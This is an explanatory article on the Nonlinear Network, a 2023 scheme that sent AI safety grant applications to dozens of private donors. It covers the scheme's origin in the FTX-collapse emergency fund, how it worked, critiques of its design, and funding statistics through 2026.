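# The Nonlinear Network: one application sent to many private donors for AI safety

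## From an emergency fund to the Network's launch

The Nonlinear Network was a funding scheme for AI safety, the effort to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. In April 2023 Nonlinear, a small nonprofit, invited people with AI safety projects to submit one application, which it would send to several dozen private donors.

The Network grew out of a relief effort five months earlier. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a large charitable fund collapsed with it. Nonlinear offered small grants to people who had been counting on that fund, then shared their applications with outside donors, who gave more than Nonlinear had expected.

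### Nonlinear and the large grantmakers

Kat Woods introduced the organisation, at first called Nonlinear Fund, on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) on 18 March 2021. The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The forum's wiki entry, *Nonlinear* (2023), gives the organisation's aim as researching, funding and seeding AI safety interventions.

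According to a speaker biography for the Foresight Institute's *Nonlinear Network Information Session*, Woods co-founded Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator that had launched 18 charities, and Charity Science Health, which helped vaccinate more than 200,000 children in India. Emerson Spartz, former head of the media company Dose, ran Nonlinear with her and gave it a six-figure sum each year. Drew Spartz, who joined full-time in April 2022, explained in a forum comment that the team dropped "Fund" from the name because it also wanted to launch its own projects, such as the Nonlinear Library, which turns forum posts into podcast episodes.

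At that time, only a few institutions funded AI safety work. The biggest was Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which spends the money of the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Another was the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose grant rounds are funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. By December 2023, SFF had given Nonlinear nearly $600,000.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which announced its closure in August 2026, made small and medium grants, many of them to individuals. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, or about $37,000 each, in *April 2023: Long-Term Future Fund grant recommendations* (2023). Not all of that money went to AI safety. The LTFF accepted 50.0% of the applications it evaluated properly, or 37.4% including those it rejected at first glance. Bergal and colleagues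 also reported a median response time of 29 days.

The FTX Future Fund was also active for most of 2022. The blogger Scott Alexander shared news of its launch in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 214* (2022). The fund hoped to spend $100 million to $1 billion a year on AI alignment, biosecurity, nuclear war and other causes that affect the long-term future. Even the lower figure is about eight times what the LTFF paid out in sixteen months. The Future Fund was also trying regranting, in which a funder gives knowledgeable individuals a budget to hand out as they see fit.

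### The collapse of FTX

The Future Fund was an offshoot of the FTX Foundation, the philanthropic arm of FTX's founder Sam Bankman-Fried. The Conversation's *FTX bankruptcy is bad news for the charities* (2022) described the lines between exchange, foundation and fund as blurry. When the exchange failed, the fund's staff resigned. A forum digest, *EA and LW Forums Weekly Summary* (2022), warned that grantees still waiting for their money were unlikely to get it. People who had received money after 11 August might face clawbacks, in which a bankrupt company's creditors recover payments it has already made. One forum post, *Bridging the FTX Funding Gap*, put FTX's share of all effective altruist funding in 2022 at roughly 35%.

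Many charities had expanded because FTX had promised them money. According to Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 250* (2022), FTX had asked charities what they could do with two or ten times as much money, and had told them to go ahead. Some now expected to lose staff, and others feared going into debt to return grants they had already spent. For *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development* (2022), Devex interviewed one grantee, an Indian foundation supporting gifted children online, that had learned of the collapse from the EA Forum and was looking for other donors.

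In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (2022), Open Philanthropy announced a temporary pause on most of its longtermist grants, which are aimed at the long-run future. It expected to ask many prospective grantees to wait a month or so, and thought it would probably fund them within three months. It kept its existing commitments and still made some urgent grants.

Open Philanthropy also opened a separate application process for people affected by the collapse, described in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* (2022). Future Fund grantees could apply if their money had never arrived, or if they had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors and depositors. For many of them, the immediate problem was getting through the next few weeks or months.

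### The Emergency Fund

On 13 November, Nonlinear offered bridge funding to any Future Fund grantee who would be substantially helped by less than $10,000 (Woods, Spartz and Spartz, 2022, *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding*). The application form took under ten minutes, and they promised to answer as soon as possible. They modelled the scheme on Fast Grants, which funded Covid research quickly. They wrote that they had "a small budget" and asked other funders to get in touch.

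Readers asked where the money came from, since a grant made from FTX funds might itself be clawed back. Nonlinear had a $250,000 Future Fund grant. Drew Spartz replied that none of it would go into the Emergency Fund and that the emergency grants would come from Nonlinear's operating budget. A note added to the announcement also lists as sources the team's personal money and money from earn-to-givers, people who take well-paid work to donate much of their income.

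The only count from the fund's early weeks is in a comment of 4 December by Minh Nguyen, an intern who worked on it. By then about 40 people had applied and Nonlinear had approved roughly ten of the most urgent requests. About eight applicants needed an answer within a week, one of them in less than three days, so the LTFF's median of 29 days would have been too slow for them. Woods followed up on applications personally. When she planned the fund with Nguyen and another intern, they decided to favour people in immediate financial trouble and projects that would otherwise have to stop. Nguyen was defending Nonlinear in a thread that had turned to accusations about its treatment of staff, and gave the number of approvals only "to my knowledge", so the figures are approximations from a sympathetic insider.

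In the same open thread, Alexander asked anyone interested in rescuing the stranded charities to email him, but cautioned that he did not expect to fill more than a few percent of the funding gap. A week later, in *Open Thread 251*, he thanked those who had written and said he would do no more coordinating.

Most of what is known about the next stage comes from Nonlinear's (2023) EA Forum post launching the Network. Alexander put the team in touch with a few dozen potential funders. Nonlinear opened a shared Slack workspace and put every application whose author consented into Airtable, an online database, where around 30 other donors could read it. The donors investigated applicants and shared their findings. Some, including Alexander, looked at Nonlinear's recommendations and preferred to leave the decisions to Nonlinear, while others decided for themselves. Together they paid out roughly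 $500,000, which Nonlinear described as "far more than we initially expected".

The Emergency Fund's grants were originally meant to be under $10,000 each, so a total of half a million dollars would require more than 50 grants, but only about 40 people had applied by early December. Either applications kept arriving or some donors gave more than the original limit. Both may be true, since Nguyen had seen one grant that came with an offer of further, non-emergency money if the recipient produced research useful to policymakers. Nonlinear did not say in its launch post how many people received money or how much each got.

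### Testing the fourfold and tenfold estimates

Nonlinear wrote that sharing applications openly, rather than keeping them to itself, had "possibly" led to four times as many people getting funded and ten times the donations. It did not publish a method for either number.

If $500,000 is ten times what donors would have given without sharing, they would otherwise have given about $50,000. Since there were also four times as many recipients, the average amount per recipient was two and a half times what it would have been.

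The figure of $50,000 for Nonlinear acting alone fits the "small budget" in the announcement and would cover ten approvals at $5,000 each. But Nguyen remembered Woods explaining on the planning call how she would distribute "six figures", when she had no assurance that other funders would join and assumed that Nonlinear's founders would pay. If the founders would have spent $100,000 of their own money, the multiple falls to five, and a larger sum would lower it further. A plan recalled from a video call is weak evidence, though perhaps no weaker than an estimate given without any working.

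It is harder to tell what caused the increase. A popular blogger introduced Nonlinear to dozens of people who already wanted to give, and at nearly the same time Nonlinear opened its database to them. The estimate attributes the increase to the database. But for donors who left their decisions to Nonlinear, the introduction was what mattered, and a short list of recommendations might have worked as well as the database. The database probably made more difference for donors who chose for themselves, since they could not have picked projects they had never seen. It is unknown how much of the $500,000 came from each kind of donor, and the split could change the multiple substantially.

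Some of the money that reached the Emergency Fund's applicants might also have gone to charity anyway. People who answered Alexander's appeal were looking for somewhere to give, and some would presumably have found another cause or another route to the same grantees. Some recipients might have got a grant from Open Philanthropy a month or two later, in which case the fund only got them money sooner, though that can matter a great deal to someone with rent due. Nonlinear's claim that "grants were made that otherwise wouldn't have happened" is plausible for at least part of the money. The tenfold figure is better read as an organiser's guess about its own fund than as a measurement of how much extra good work the fund paid for.

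Even if the guess was right, it describes unusual conditions. The applicants were Future Fund grantees, so another funder had already reviewed and agreed to fund their projects, and donors with day jobs could rely on that judgment. In an ordinary open round, anyone may apply, and donors have to judge unscreened proposals themselves. The donors' motives were also unusual, because they were responding to a public emergency in which a few thousand dollars, sent quickly, could keep a project going.

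The supply of projects was also unusual. Alexander had remarked that in the year before the collapse FTX "ate every opportunity so quickly" that other funders struggled to find good unfunded projects. Within days of the collapse, a whole portfolio of projects needed funding again. A shared list of applications is likely to look most useful at such a time. The Emergency Fund supports the more modest claim that a few dozen private donors will read applications in a common database, compare notes and give substantial sums when the projects have already had some vetting and the need is plain. Nonlinear had yet to find out whether donors would do the same for new proposals in a normal month.

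### The launch posts

The Network launched publicly on 12 April 2023. The team published a short post, *Apply to >30 AI safety funders in one application* (KatSpartz, Spartz and Spartz, 2023), on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. "KatSpartz" is Woods's user name. Drew Spartz posted a nearly identical text on the EA Forum the same day. The posts now give different numbers of funders, "~30 so far" on LessWrong and "~50 so far" on the EA Forum, and their titles differ accordingly.

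The higher number was most likely a later edit. *Summaries of top forum posts (27th March to 16th April)* (2023), a digest by Zoe Williams published on 17 April, listed the announcement with "more than 30" in its title and described the network as growing. Williams named Drew Spartz first among the authors, which suggests that the entry was for the EA Forum version. If so, Nonlinear raised the number there after the digest's cut-off and did not change the LessWrong post. The starting figure of about 30 matches the number of donors who had shared the Emergency Fund's database, so the Network may have begun with much the same group, although Nonlinear did not say this.

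Woods also advertised the scheme on Facebook, where staff from the large grantmakers joined the comments. Akash copied part of that discussion to LessWrong in *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)* (2023) and summarised the offer as review by "50+ funders". The transcript does not date Woods's post. The larger figure makes it more likely that she posted in the second half of April or later than on launch day, unless she was using a newer count on Facebook than her colleagues were using on the forums.

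In both forum posts the team called the Network "an experiment". They started with AI safety because they expected powerful AI soon, and planned to extend the scheme to other causes if it worked. They wrote that they were aware of "many valid critiques of this idea" but did not list any, explaining that they were keeping the post short "so we actually ship it".

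## How an application reached donors

According to Nonlinear's launch post, applicants filled in a form, Nonlinear put their applications into a database, and donors read them and wrote to anyone they wanted to fund.

### Applying

Applicants could write a new application or paste in one they had already sent to another effective altruist funder. Nonlinear also invited people to apply while they were still waiting to hear from other funders, so the LTFF and the Network's donors might be reading the same proposal at the same time.

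Projects did not have to be technical. Nonlinear's examples included forecasting, field-building (bringing new people into AI safety) and "meta" projects, which support other people's work. A reader on the EA Forum asked whether money for learning AI safety skills would qualify and was told it would. On LessWrong, an undergraduate with published machine learning research wanted to do personal research and had no plans to start an organisation. Under the post by KatSpartz and colleagues, the student was told that some funders preferred individuals while others preferred existing organisations, and was advised to try the LTFF too.

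It was less clear whether someone without a project should apply. An entrepreneur with no technical background asked on the EA Forum whether to do so in the hope of meeting a team that needed a co-founder. The only reply came from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, which was looking for founders for its own projects.

Applicants could ask for anything from "single digit thousands to single digit millions" of dollars. According to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, the median AI safety grant was about $25,000 at the LTFF, $100,000 at SFF and $257,000 at Open Philanthropy, so the Network's range included the typical grant at all three. The top of the range looks ambitious, since a single grant of $1 million would have been about twice what all the Emergency Fund's donors had paid out. Nonlinear did not publish how much the Network's donors could afford to give, or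 explain how several of them might jointly fund one large project.

The form opened in April with a deadline of 17 May. That date clashed with the deadline for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, so Nonlinear moved its own to 24 May, giving applicants six weeks in total.

Nonlinear had mentioned asking applicants for consent with the Emergency Fund but did not mention it for the Network, perhaps because anyone who applied to the Network was asking it to share the application. But applicants could agree to that without knowing who the donors were, whether donors could pass the file on, or how long it would stay in the database. This matters most for pasted applications, because text written for one grantmaker might include a salary, a health problem or a frank remark about a former employer. The applicant would need to reread it to check that they were willing to show it to several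 dozen strangers.

Nonlinear did not explain who checked applications before donors saw them, if anyone did. In both comment threads, one applicant reported training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to shut itself down every time it received a certain instruction, and believed that this essentially solved AI alignment. The applicant wanted money for hardware to test larger models. A specialist would know that one trained response in a small model is weak evidence about powerful systems, but an earn-to-giver working in finance might not. Nonlinear could have screened out such an application, attached a comment to it or passed it on unchanged.

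### What donors received

Donors also had to apply by 24 May, and Nonlinear promised them access to the database "soon after". The original timetable had left a week between the applicants' deadline and the donors' deadline. Nonlinear could have used that week to sort the applications, but it lost the gap when it gave applicants the extra week.

Donors had to apply, so Nonlinear could presumably turn some away, but it published no criteria. It may have considered their wealth, giving record or knowledge of AI safety, or it may have accepted everyone. Catalyze Impact's later *AI Safety Seed Funding Network*, which planned a round for February 2025, set minimum contributions of $15,000 for donors in its nonprofit circle and $20,000 for members of its investor network. These minimums keep out people who are merely curious, but they don't test a donor's judgment.

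Nonlinear planned to show donors the applications that matched their interests, such as interpretability (the study of what goes on inside an AI model), forecasting, field-building, novel research directions and "moonshots" (long shots with a very large payoff). It did not say who would label the applications, or whether donors could also browse all of them. It is easy to tell whether a project is about forecasting, but whether it is a moonshot is a matter of opinion. Some applicants would oversell their work if they labelled it themselves. Labelling by Nonlinear would have given it a good deal of influence over which donors saw which proposals, and a badly labelled application might never have reached the one donor who would have funded it.

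A donor who liked a project could contact the applicant directly or ask Nonlinear to help coordinate. Each donor decided separately, with no common budget or vote, so an applicant needed to persuade only one of them. Woods said on Facebook that Nonlinear would probably set up channels where donors could discuss applicants.

Nonlinear did not announce how the money would then reach the applicant, which is a practical problem for small projects. In the United States, donors can usually deduct a gift to a registered charity from their taxable income, but not a gift to an individual researcher. A donor who wanted the deduction would have needed a charity willing to take the money and pay the researcher.

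### Applicants who heard nothing

Donors did not have to send rejections. Nonlinear presented this as a benefit, since donors would avoid "the awkwardness of directly rejecting applicants" and would not have dozens of people trying to win them over. Applicants would no longer have to approach funders one by one and be rejected by each. But an applicant who heard nothing could not tell whether donors had read the proposal and thought it poor or nobody had opened it.

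How often the second case arose would depend on how much the donors read. Suppose there were 50 donors and each had a 2% chance of opening any given file, independently of the others. The average application would have one reader, but about 36% of applications would have none (0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times is 0.36). If the chance were 10%, the average application would have five readers and fewer than 1% would have none. The 2% and 10% figures are invented, because Nonlinear published nothing about how many files donors opened. Without that information, an applicant who received no replies could not tell how likely it was that nobody had read the application.

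An applicant whose proposal had failed to convince ten readers should probably rethink it, while one whose proposal nobody had read could reasonably send the same text elsewhere. The LTFF did send applicants an answer, but Nonlinear gave no date by which donors would decide, so its applicants did not know when to stop waiting.

Nonlinear could have kept applicants better informed with little effort by telling them how many donors had opened their applications, or by writing to everyone when the round closed. It announced neither measure, though it may have done something similar in private.

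### Nonlinear as go-between

Under the LessWrong post by KatSpartz and colleagues, a reader commented that the Network was a good idea but that they did not trust Nonlinear to run it, because of accusations on the EA Forum about its management. Nonlinear's team replied, "We're not making funding decisions," and said they were only helping funders and applicants find each other. The reader later softened the criticism, partly because moderators had banned one of the accusers for using a fake second account, but did not withdraw it.

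The team's statement fits the announced design, in which donors held the money and made their own decisions. But Nonlinear ran the form, admitted the donors and controlled the database. If it left out an application, the effect would be the same as if every donor had rejected it, and the applicant would have no way of knowing. Nonlinear also did not say whether donors could let it choose for them, as some had with the Emergency Fund. If they could, Nonlinear would have been making funding decisions itself.

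Another LessWrong reader wanted to apply but did not want to depend on an organisation with a disputed reputation. The reader asked for a "mechanically checkable tool", such as open-source software, that would give Nonlinear no say over who could apply to whom. No reply to the proposal appears in the thread. Open code would have let applicants check how the software matched applications to donors, but they would still have had to trust Nonlinear about which donors it had let in.

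### The first round

Very little is public about what happened after the deadline. When a commenter on the EA Forum asked when funders would be able to see the applications, Nonlinear replied, "We aim to send it out to funders within the next 48 hours." No later comment in the thread confirms that donors got access on time.

The most detailed account from an applicant is in interview notes on a site run by Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company. The notes seem to date from the summer of 2023. The applicant, a student about to start a master's degree, was planning to evaluate AI models and had realised that the computing would cost more than a trivial amount. The student already had a field-building grant from Open Philanthropy but had never applied for research money. The Network's application looked simple, was due at a convenient time, and offered a chance to meet a more varied group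 of funders, where a few major players with strong views would not decide what was worth funding. The student had also recently told others about the Network and thought it would be good to try it.

The notes end with an empty section headed "Grant Rationale (draft)", so the interviewer was presumably considering a grant. The interviewer may well have found the project in the Network's database, since one of the questions was about how the student came to apply through Nonlinear. If so, at least one application led to a conversation with a possible funder, as Nonlinear had intended. The notes do not record whether the student got any money.

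AI Safety Camp, which lets newcomers try out AI safety research in teams, had a less encouraging experience. It had taken some 250 people through its first eight editions and was short of money. After the ninth edition, a forum user asked which funders the camp had approached and mentioned Nonlinear. One of the organisers described the Network as a group of donors and guessed that most did not have much to spend. The organiser did not know which donors, if any, had tried to evaluate the camp, or why they had not funded it. The no-rejection rule makes this uncertainty likely, and here it affected an established programme whose organisers had long experience of raising money. This is only one case, and the organiser did not say when the camp applied.

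The only overall assessment of the round is in the summary of a talk Woods gave for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies. The summary describes the first funding round as "successful" but includes no figures, and it is unclear whether success meant many applications, donors or grants. It also wrongly describes the Network as a Foresight Institute initiative, so its writer may not have known the scheme well. The recording of the talk is undated, and if Woods spoke before the summer of 2023, the successful round could have been the Emergency Fund.

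Searches have found no total for the money donated, no list of donors and no page for the Network on Nonlinear's own website. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* mentions the Network in one sentence and gives no amount. In a comment under it, a reader posted a rough table of expected funding for 2024 that included $1 million for "Nonlinear fund and donors". The reader gave no basis for the figure, which covers more than the Network. The overview's author later added up the actual grants of 2024 and got $111.2 million for the whole field, with no line for Nonlinear. Any money from the Network would be either part of the $1 million under "Other" or missing from the count, as private gifts easily could be.

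### Plans for later rounds

In the same talk, Woods discussed plans for future rounds with matching and quadratic funding. The summary does not explain either term or say who would have provided the money.

In matching, a funder promises to add to other people's donations at a set rate. At a one-to-one rate, a project receives $2,000 when a donor gives it $1,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) introduced such a scheme in 2025, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

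Quadratic funding is a form of matching in which the number of donors matters more than the size of their gifts. To calculate how much a project should receive, the organiser adds up the square roots of its donations and squares the total. A central pool pays the difference between that amount and what the donors gave. If one person gives $400, the root is 20 and its square is 400, so the pool adds nothing. If four people give $100 each, the roots add up to 40 and the square is 1,600, so the pool adds $1,200 to the donors' $400. When the pool is too small to cover every project, the organiser scales the payments down.

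Under either system, donors would still choose for themselves, but their choices would also direct someone else's money. Quadratic funding would also make vetting donors more important, because one person who joined under four names and gave $100 under each would draw the same $1,200 from the pool as four separate donors.

No evidence has turned up that Nonlinear tried either idea. A LessWrong reader asked under the launch post whether the Network would run again, and no reply appears. The only sign of another round is in AISafety.com's directory of funders, *Funding* (2026). The directory, last updated on 19 March 2026, lists the Network as closed to applications, with the note "Last round was in 2024". It gives no source for the date, and no announcement of a 2024 round has surfaced. Nonlinear may have advertised a round only privately, or the year may be wrong. The date probably does not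 refer to Nonlinear's grants for AI safety advocacy, which have their own entry.

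## The case for one application and more donors

Nonlinear argued that a shared form and database would save work for applicants and donors, who had trouble finding each other. It also argued that a larger and more varied group of donors would fund good projects that the large grantmakers had missed. Either claim could be true without the other. A common form for Open Philanthropy, the LTFF and SFF, for example, would have saved applicants work without giving them access to new donors.

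### One form instead of many

Nonlinear had spoken to dozens of earn-to-givers, many of whom wanted to fund AI safety projects but did not know where to find any. Applicants did not know where to find donors either. Many had heard of only one or two funders, and some thought it was "LTFF or bust" (referring to the Long-Term Future Fund), so they gave up before starting.

If a first application takes *h* hours and adapting it for each further funder takes *a* hours, applying to *n* funders takes *h* + (*n* − 1)*a* hours. For example, if the first application takes ten hours and each adaptation takes two, applying to five funders takes 18 hours and applying to thirty takes 68. With a common form, the applicant spends ten hours however many funders read it. An applicant who already has a written application can paste it into the form in a few minutes.

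The only applicant whose hours are on record, a student whom Manifold Markets interviewed, spent about 20 hours on planning and less than one on a rough budget. A common form cannot shorten the planning, which takes the same time however many donors read the result. If adapting the application for each additional donor had taken an hour, applying to five donors separately would have taken the student about 25 hours instead of 21.

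The Network's form did not replace all the others, either. Anyone who also applied to the LTFF, as KatSpartz and colleagues recommended, still spent h + a hours on applications. Hardly anyone would have written to thirty private donors separately, so few people saved the 58 hours in the example above. Instead, applicants gained access to donors they could not have found on their own.

Applicants were still filling in repetitive forms three years later. The team behind grantmaking.ai, a public database of AI safety projects that launched in 2026, set out to spare them from answering the same questions on several slightly different forms and explaining the same things to each donor by email. Manifund's *Find funding, fast* told readers that they could import an existing proposal into the new database with one click. (Manifund is a website where people post public requests for funding.)

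### The donors' reading time

A commenter on the EA Forum worried that applying to many funders at once would take up more of grantmakers' already scarce time. Time was scarce at the LTFF, which received 878 applications between March 2022 and March 2023, compared with 211 in 2020, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. EA Funds, the organisation that ran it, had one full-time employee.

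No reply to the commenter appears in the thread, but some assumed numbers give an idea of the time required. If 300 people apply and 50 donors each spend ten minutes on every application, that takes 2,500 hours in total, or 50 hours per donor. Few people with a full-time job would do that. If interest filters show each donor only 30 applications, the total falls to 250 hours, or five hours per donor. One professional who spent an hour on each application would need 300 hours.

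Most of the hours would come from donors who are not grantmakers. An earn-to-giver who reads proposals on a Sunday takes no time away from the LTFF. The LTFF would lose time only if the Network encouraged more people to apply there too, as the team's advice on LessWrong might have done. Fifty donors who each look up the same applicant also duplicate some work, though they can reduce this by sharing what they find, as the Emergency Fund's donors did.

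People willing to read applications may be easier to find than the commenter feared. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), Scott Alexander, who runs the ACX Grants programme, thanked about 100 people who had offered to evaluate or advise. He had not called on them because no application clearly matched their expertise. Their offers don't show that they would have been good evaluators.

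### Why large grantmakers might miss good projects

Another reader of the launch post asked why the Network's applicants would not already have funding. The reader had heard several times from big funders that they paid for everything in AI safety that deserved money, and that the field really needed more good people.

In Nonlinear's comment thread, Woods gave several reasons for involving more donors. Often only one person at a large grantmaker reviews an application, and that person may be tired or hungry, know little about the subject or misunderstand the proposal. Funders also have different values, even when they are all utilitarians. Someone who has spent their career in universities may be better at spotting academic talent than entrepreneurs. Woods also thought that it was much harder to get money outside London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and that large grantmakers often had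 no time for small grants.

Her point about single reviewers is partly right, judging by *Our grantmaking process* from the ARM Fund, a spin-off from the LTFF. One investigator studies each application, writes an assessment and scores the application from −5 to +5. Other fund managers may then read both documents and add scores, and the fund approves a grant if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. More than one person can therefore influence the decision, but the others read the investigator's opinion before scoring, so they may well repeat any misunderstanding of the proposal.

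A second commenter agreed with Woods about small grants and explained that checking an application takes the same amount of time whatever the size of the grant. For example, if it took 20 hours, a grantmaker would move $500 per hour of work on a $10,000 grant and $50,000 per hour on a $1 million grant. A busy grantmaker will sensibly start with the large one. The same commenter had heard that funders ask new ventures why nobody else has funded them yet, so founders without personal connections never get their first grant.

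More generally, Woods argued that judging AI safety projects is more like judging startups than judging bridge-builders. Engineers know why bridges stay up and soon find out when one fails, so a few experts can make good decisions. Startup investors have much less evidence to guide them, and most of the companies backed by Y Combinator, perhaps the best-known startup investor, fail. But investors do eventually learn whether a company made money. In AI safety, Woods pointed out, people still disagree about whether the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has done more good than harm, because he may have influenced the founding of OpenAI. She concluded that the field should have more evaluators, so that fewer good people are overlooked.

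The comparison gives a good reason to doubt the experts. It gives less reason to trust a new group of donors, who have the same poor feedback and usually less experience. Adding evaluators helps if each of them notices something the others miss. Suppose each one recognises a good project half the time. A single evaluator then misses half of the good projects, while three evaluators judging independently would all miss only one in eight. (More evaluators also make it likelier that someone funds a harmful project.)

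Getting donors to judge applicants independently is the hard part. Donors who all follow one recommendation add money but no new judgment. Woods wanted "uncorrelated minds", but she also planned channels where donors could discuss applicants, and some Emergency Fund donors had left the choice entirely to Nonlinear.

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) describes a successful early grant. In August 2023, four individuals gave the AI safety research group Timaeus $143,000 to get started. Timaeus later merged with an organisation called Resolution, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave $160 million, its largest AI safety grant. Manifund chose this example while raising money, and it is unclear whether any large grantmaker had turned Timaeus down. One of the four, Evan Hubinger, had also been an LTFF fund manager. The case is therefore good evidence that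 individuals can start something valuable with a small grant, but weaker evidence that outsiders see what professional grantmakers miss.

### Were good projects going without money?

Caleb Parikh, the head of EA Funds, was sceptical. In Facebook comments copied into *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)*, Parikh asked Woods for examples of good AI safety projects that had failed to get funding in the past year. Parikh thought that many of the projects funders were passing over either had little potential or struck those funders as harmful.

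Woods replied that the most common examples were people who got some money but less than they needed. Through the Network, a private donor could top up a grant that a professional had already checked. But the first funder may have given less on purpose. A LessWrong commenter suggested that some projects become riskier, relative to their benefits, as they grow. The donor would need to find out whether the first funder had run short of money or had doubts.

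Thomas Larsen, who evaluated grants at EA Funds, disagreed with Parikh and listed uses for more money:

- giving more to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, so it could hire more people and pay them better;
- funding another organisation to evaluate AI models;
- creating a new regranting programme;
- raising independent alignment researchers' pay to about $150,000 a year, so that they could spend money to save time;
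- lowering the bar for applications that arrive unprompted, because some that funders would have accepted a year earlier were now being refused, although Larsen was confident they would do good.

Larsen also argued that if effective altruists had $10 billion and ten years until very powerful AI, it would be reasonable to spend $1 billion a year. Larsen guessed that they were spending $100 million to $200 million a year. The Network's donors could have helped with the applications that fell below the funding bar at the time. Most of the other items needed a founder or much more money.

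Akash, who copied the discussion to LessWrong, was more concerned about people who never apply. Before FTX collapsed, its regrantors had sought out people and given them grants that the LTFF would probably also have made if those people had thought to apply. Akash suspected that the large grantmakers spent little time looking for such people. He recommended shorter forms, funds for particular groups such as people changing careers, and a friendly person to help others think of ways to use money. The Network had an easy form, and Nonlinear told readers to push through their imposter syndrome, but the Network still waited for people to apply.

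Nobody in the comments Akash selected named a good project that every funder had rejected, though someone may have named one elsewhere. An example might not have changed anyone's mind, because Parikh was describing projects that looked poor by the funders' own standards, and Woods thought those standards might be wrong. Parikh could have answered any example by saying that competent people had already reviewed it and refused to fund it. Results might eventually settle the argument, but Woods had argued that clear results are rare in AI safety.

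Better evidence against Parikh came after the Network's launch. The Long-Term Future Fund was unsure how much money it would have, so it put on hold roughly the lowest-ranked 40% of grants above its funding bar. Projects the fund considered worth funding went without its money, at least for a while. One person in the discussion had just talked to an applicant who did not know about the hold. A donor with access to those applications could have been very useful.

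The student in the interview notes, Gabe Mukobi, is an example on the other side. Mukobi later received a grant through Manifund for a research project, but did not use the money because David Krueger's lab could pay, and told funders to support other projects. It is unclear whether this was the project Mukobi had submitted to the Network.

### How many applications funders accept

In its launch post, Nonlinear encouraged people to apply by claiming that many funders accept over half of the applications they receive. It cited SFF, the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports effective altruist groups and projects.

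For the LTFF, the claim was true only of applications that got past a first look. In *Long-Term Future Fund December 2021 grant recommendations*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues gave an acceptance rate of 54%, excluding applications rejected at first glance. The fund's later rate was 50.0% without those early rejections and 37.4% with them. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* reports 263 grants from 878 applications, or 30%, although some of the other applicants will have withdrawn or gone to another funder.

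The EA Infrastructure Fund fits the claim better. Its *September-December 2021* (2022) reports an acceptance rate of 78.5%, compared with just under 71% for the four months before and the four months after. The fund suspected that the rate was higher because an unusually large share of applications came from university groups, which tend to do well, so the higher figure is not much help to someone proposing AI safety research. I found no acceptance rate for SFF from 2023.

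Recent open rounds have been far more selective. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that grantmaking.ai divided $1 million among 33 of 581 applications in its first round, or 5.7%. ACX Grants funded 42 of 654 in 2025, or 6.4%, but it covers every cause, not just AI safety. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications for its Alignment Project, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or less than 7.5%.

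Part of the difference in acceptance rates comes from how these schemes work. A round with a fixed budget accepts a smaller share when more people apply. If twice as many had applied to grantmaking.ai, the same 33 grants would have meant a rate of 2.8%. A fund that accepts every application that meets a set standard can keep its rate steady as long as it has money. The lower rate in 2026 therefore doesn't show that proposals had become nine times worse since 2021.

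SFF's figure is much higher, but it may greatly overstate an ordinary applicant's chances. Manifund quotes SFF as reporting that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds received a Speculation Grant. These are quick grants made by about 40 people, each with a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. A Speculation Grant also guarantees an applicant a place in the evaluation, so the 95% describes a group mostly selected through the grant itself.

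The grantmaking.ai round also bears on Parikh's question. Reviewers endorsed 91 applications and only 33 got money, so at least 58 endorsed projects received nothing from the round. At the average grant of about $30,300, funding all 58 would have cost another $1.76 million. Some may have found money elsewhere, and an endorsement may have meant only mild approval. Alexander similarly told rejected ACX applicants on Astral Codex Ten that many of them had great ideas, but that the programme lacked money, could not evaluate them in enough depth or had conflicts of interest.

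### Who has the money in 2026

AI safety has much more money than when Larsen made his estimate, but most of it still comes from a few funders. Manifund lists 13 funders that expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, of which $1 billion (54%) is from Coefficient Giving. In 2025, Coefficient's share was about 72% among the funders with a known figure. Its share is falling partly because of newcomers such as the OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250 million in 2026 after giving nothing in 2025. These totals are rough, because some money is counted twice when one funder gives through another, and Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general.

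Some of the funders also share donors. An applicant who approaches Coefficient Giving, SFF and the newer Lightcone Commons is partly asking the same person, Dustin Moskovitz. His fortune funds Coefficient Giving, he is paying for $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and he has put money into Lightcone Commons.

A common application would reach only a small part of this money. Six of the 13 funders take general applications, and together they expect to give about $142 million, less than 8% of the total. Coefficient invites proposals for particular programmes but usually finds grantees through its own research. For the largest sums, being known to the right staff probably matters more than how many forms an applicant fills in.

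The LTFF, once the only funder some applicants had heard of, gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025. It announced its closure in August 2026, which its departing managers attributed partly to institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy. EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has one full-time employee, about $0.9 million of the LTFF's remaining money and an expected budget of $4 million for the year.

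People who want small grants have another option in BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organisation. By November 2026, it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, or about $7,200 each. The application for its smallest grants takes around 15 minutes, so filling in a second form is little burden, and a decision takes five days on average.

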